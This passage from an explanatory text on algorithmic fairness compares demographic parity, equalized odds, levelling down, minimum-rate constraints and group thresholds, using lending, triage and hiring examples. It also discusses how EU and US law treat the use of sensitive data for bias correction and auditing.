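Of the two lending rules compared earlier, rule A met equalized odds and rule B met demographic parity. Switching from A to B gives group 0 ten more loans, four to people who would repay and six to people who would default. It takes ten loans from group 1, eight from people who would have repaid. Whether this is an improvement depends largely on what a default does to the borrower. If the bank absorbs the loss, the six defaulters gain something. If they lose their homes or their good credit, the bank has harmed members of the group it meant to help, and may have lowered that group's future base rate. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises fairness metrics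 for neglecting such long-term harms. Parity is therefore easier to defend for small loans where the bank bears the loss than for mortgages.

### The case against, tested on medical triage

The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores real differences in need. Suppose a hospital has 300 urgent care places for two groups of 1,000 people each, and 100 people in group 0 and 200 in group 1 need one. With a perfect test, the hospital could treat everyone who needs urgent care. Parity gives each group 150 places, so 50 healthy people in group 0 get a place while 50 sick people in group 1 don't.

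Parity would also hold exactly if the hospital handed out group 1's 150 places at random, even though only about 30 would go to people who need them. This would violate equality of opportunity, because the hospital would be treating 15% of the sick people in group 1 and all of those in group 0.

In triage, it doesn't matter whether the gap in need is unjust, because the label measures a patient's claim to help, which is just as strong whatever caused the illness. If past discrimination made group 1 sicker, that is a reason to give the group more places, and parity gives it fewer than it needs. Lending is different because the label measures a risk to the lender, and an unjust cause can be a reason not to hold that risk against the applicant.

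All of this assumes that the label measures need correctly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that triage systems regularly underestimate the needs of ethnic minorities, for example because they use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. People with less access to care have lower costs. If the records show only 100 of the 200 sick people in group 1, both groups appear to have a base rate of 10%. A classifier that predicts the records perfectly then satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but leaves half of group 1's sick people untreated. No penalty on the score can correct this, so the hospital needs a better label, such as a clinical measure of illness.

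### Levelling down

Parity can also make one group worse off without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed all of them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common fairness methods similarly make one group worse off without helping the other. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also sends more healthy people for scans. If a gap remains when the extra false alarms become unacceptable, the developer can still close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, but the model then misses more cancers among white patients and no Black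 patient is better off.

Parity requires two groups to receive favorable decisions at the same rate, but it doesn't specify what that rate should be. Developers tend to choose the most accurate classifier that meets this condition. This usually means changing borderline decisions in both groups, so the shared rate falls between the two original rates.

Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this with standard examples from two fairness libraries. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult data to equalize acceptance rates, true positive rates or true negative rates. Each time, the rate rose in the group where it had been lower and fell in the other. A reweighting method in IBM's library had the same effect on German credit data. Because one group gained, these results alone don't show whether the harm to the other was needless, as the researchers acknowledge.

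The evidence from image classifiers is more worrying. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most published fairness methods for images narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group. None of the methods used held-out data to determine error rates. A large image network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, so error rates on those examples barely differ between groups, and a penalty on the difference has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new images probably shrank because the networks became worse overall.

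A developer who reports only the difference between two groups' rates will not notice which group's rate changed. Reporting each group's rates before and after the correction takes one more line, and it would have shown the problem in the 2018 Adult experiment, where men's true positive rate fell and women's hardly changed.

### When levelling down might be justified

Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, so they consider an equal outcome better in at least one respect than an unequal one, even if it leaves people worse off. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarians want everyone to reach an adequate level, so neither has a reason to favour a change that benefits nobody.

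The objection is much weaker when the benefit is scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges could not afford to raise every programme to the same level, so equality requires spending less on the men. In the cancer example, they treat accurate prediction as a benefit that one group can have without taking it from another, which is true, but the scans that follow may be limited. If a clinic has a fixed number of scans, it can offer more to one group only by offering fewer to the other, so Black patients may benefit from the scans that white patients lose.

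Levelling down can also be a temporary form of pressure. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model that works well for only one group, which would give the company a commercial reason to fix it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such justifications in principle, but argue that they rarely apply in machine learning, because developers seldom state any goal beyond making the groups' numbers match.

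### Minimum levels for every group

Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, where the developer chooses a minimum acceptance rate, or a minimum true positive rate, that every group has to reach. Lowering the better-off group's rate doesn't help meet this constraint. When they raised the minimum acceptance rate on the Adult data, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together. They show these results for the training data because the test data were noisier.

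Levelling up usually costs more accuracy than ordinary parity. We can calculate how much in the made-up population from the first section:

| Rule | Accepts, group 0 | Accepts, group 1 | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 50% | 92% | 42 points | 72.1% |
| Most accurate with parity | 76% | 76% | 0 | 68.7% |
| Group 0 raised to 92% | 92% | 92% | 0 | 66.6% |
| Group 0 raised to 76% | 76% | 92% | 16 points | 70.1% |

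Raising group 0's acceptance rate to 92% achieves parity without rejecting anyone in group 1 whom the most accurate rule accepts, but it lowers accuracy by 2.1 points more than ordinary parity does. It accepts more people in group 0 than ordinary parity does, and only 28% of these additional people have label 1. If label 1 means cancer, the other 72% get an unnecessary scan, which may be acceptable. If label 1 means repayment, the other 72% get a loan that they will fail to repay, and it is doubtful whether that counts as levelling up.

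In the last row, group 0 gets everything it would get under ordinary parity, and group 1 loses nothing. Accuracy is also higher than under parity. Someone who cares only about how group 0 fares should prefer this option, but it won't satisfy people who object to the gap itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern on the Adult data, and they leave the choice of minimum to whoever is responsible for the decisions.

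### Different treatment through proxies

Lenders and employers often have to make decisions without the sensitive variable Z, so developers use it only during training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that such a classifier still treats the groups differently, but through other inputs and less accurately than if it used Z directly.

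They illustrate this with simulated hiring data. Past employers had hired people based only on experience, and women averaged 5 years of it, compared with 11 for men. The classifier's inputs were experience and hair length, which was irrelevant to the job, but women tended to have longer hair. Training for parity nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair. The classifier rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less experience.

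The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues added an artificial bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a classifier for parity without gender as an input. It rejected 43 students in the test data whom an ordinarily trained classifier would have admitted, including five women. These women resembled male applicants in other characteristics, such as country of origin and research interests. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* describes the effect as favouring applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women would therefore put a woman who had entered a male-dominated field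 at a disadvantage.

Lipton and colleagues prefer openly applying a separate threshold to each group. Separate thresholds are the most accurate way to reach parity, and they preserve the ranking within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman. The developer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. Policymakers can discuss a threshold more easily than a penalty weight.

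Their experiments support this, though they tested only one early training method. On the admissions data, that method could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Group thresholds raised it to about 100% and lost less than one additional point of accuracy. More recently, Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, adjusted group thresholds to approximately satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at the same time. On the COMPAS data and newer census records, this changed few decisions and reduced accuracy little more than necessary. But their method sometimes chooses between two thresholds at random, which a rejected applicant may find hard to accept.

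The objection about proxies does not apply when a penalty removes the influence of an irrelevant input that ordinary training used as a stand-in for Z. A developer can find out what the penalty did by listing the people whose decisions changed and the inputs whose weights changed most. An input that gained weight without helping to predict the label, like hair length, is serving as a stand-in for Z. Lipton and colleagues also warn that developers have an incentive to add such inputs, because they make parity easier to reach.

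### Using sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among them, so a developer who penalises a classifier's dependence on either needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

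For the special categories, the main exception for bias correction is now Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The original Act gave a similar permission only to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or have them developed. Article 4a extends it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

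Using the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
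- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

These conditions are easier to meet with some methods than with others. A developer who trains with a penalty or an adversary can delete Z afterwards. Group thresholds require Z for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete it. A later audit will need fresh data, and the ban on access by other parties makes it hard to send the records to an outside auditor.

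The European Commission proposed to require only that the processing be "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council raised this to "strictly necessary", as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter standard in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Disability Forum, or EDF (2026), still objected that the reform makes sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers. The final text only partly addresses this objection. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias and correct it, but Article 4a states that the other organisations have no obligation to do so.

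According to Cuatrecasas, that separate duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The permission to use sensitive data applies earlier, so that providers can prepare.

Article 4a deals only with data protection. A lender who meets all its conditions can still break discrimination law, which generally forbids treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Setting different thresholds for different groups is an obvious risk. Wilms and Heitz ask whether courts should treat a classifier that imitates such thresholds without using Z, like the one in their test, the same way as explicit group thresholds. They also ask what would remain of the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination if so.

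### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two main kinds of employment discrimination in the US. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including through proxies. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. An employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary, but may still lose if it refused to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

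Using the sensitive variable Z at decision time is legally very risky. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring classifier counts as such a test, the explicit group-specific thresholds that Lipton and colleagues recommend are illegal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction.

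The law is less settled on using Z only in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it fairly for everyone. Lipton and colleagues think training with Z and then deciding without it fits this part of the ruling well. Their own results weaken the comparison, though. They argue that a classifier that can fully reconstruct sex from other inputs is no less suspect than one that takes sex as an input. For lenders, the phrase "any aspect of a credit transaction" might cover training too.

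Disparate impact law gives employers a reason to run the sweep described earlier, because it may reveal an alternative that is almost as accurate and has a smaller gap. Wilms and Heitz propose using the trade-off frontier to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, but their frontier includes classifiers that apply different thresholds to different groups. If an employer may not use such thresholds, a better point on the frontier doesn't prove that the employer had a lawful alternative, and it is fairer to compare the employer's classifier with others that don't use Z when making decisions.

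Federal enforcement has weakened since an April 2025 executive order made disparate impact cases a low priority for agencies. The order could not repeal Title VII, so employees can still sue. Disparate impact claims are less secure in lending, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. Lenders need to check which version of the regulation is in force, as well as state law.

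### When nobody recorded Z

Many organisations do not know which groups the people in their data belong to, but they need this information for only some of those people to train and audit a classifier. They can ask a sample of people to volunteer it, calculate the penalty from those who do, and use all the data for the classification loss. In the EU, explicit consent is a separate legal basis for using sensitive data. The main weakness of sampling volunteers is that they may differ from people who decline.

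Lenders more often guess the group from names and addresses. Suppose that, among people who really belong to the same group, a wrong guess is unrelated to the score. Let a be the share of people guessed to be in group 1 who really are, and b the share of people guessed to be in group 0 who are really in group 1. Each guessed group is then a mixture of the two real ones, and subtracting their acceptance rates gives

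measured gap = (a − b) × true gap.

With two equally large groups and 20% wrong guesses in each, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. An auditor who knows a and b can correct the measured gap by dividing it by a − b, here 0.6, but this increases the sampling error in the same proportion. The correction is almost useless when the guesses are poor. In the admissions data of Lipton and colleagues, a model predicted gender from the other inputs with an AUC of only 0.59. For two equally large groups and normally distributed predictions, that makes a − b about 0.13. A 10-point gap would then look like 1.3 points, and the correction would multiply the sampling error by almost eight.

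Training is less sensitive to such random errors. The formula applies at every threshold, so if a and b differ and the score is independent of the guessed group, it is also independent of the true group. The errors only shrink the penalty, which a larger λ can offset. Group thresholds are more sensitive to them, as the earlier example with wrong guesses showed.

In practice, though, the errors are rarely random, because a person's address affects both the lender's guess and the classifier's score. Suppose there are 100 people in each group. The lender correctly guesses the group of everyone in group 0 and of the 60 members of group 1 who live in neighbourhoods where their group is the majority. It mistakes the other 40 for members of group 0. The classifier accepts 56 people from group 0, 30 of the 60, and 14 of the 40. That is 70 of the 140 people the lender believes are in group 0 and 30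 of the 60 it believes are in group 1, so both guessed groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. A penalty on the gap between the guessed groups would therefore be zero, even though the true acceptance rates are 56% for group 0 and 44% for group 1, a gap of 12 points.

Guessing someone's group doesn't avoid the legal restrictions either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly can belong to the special categories, so guessing someone's ethnicity may need the same justification as recording it. The best safeguard is for the auditor to take a sample of people whose true group is known and compare those whose group the lender guessed correctly with those whose group it guessed wrong. If the sample included 200 members of group 1 whom the lender classified correctly and 200 whom it misclassified, the difference between 50% and 35% would be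 about three times its standard error.
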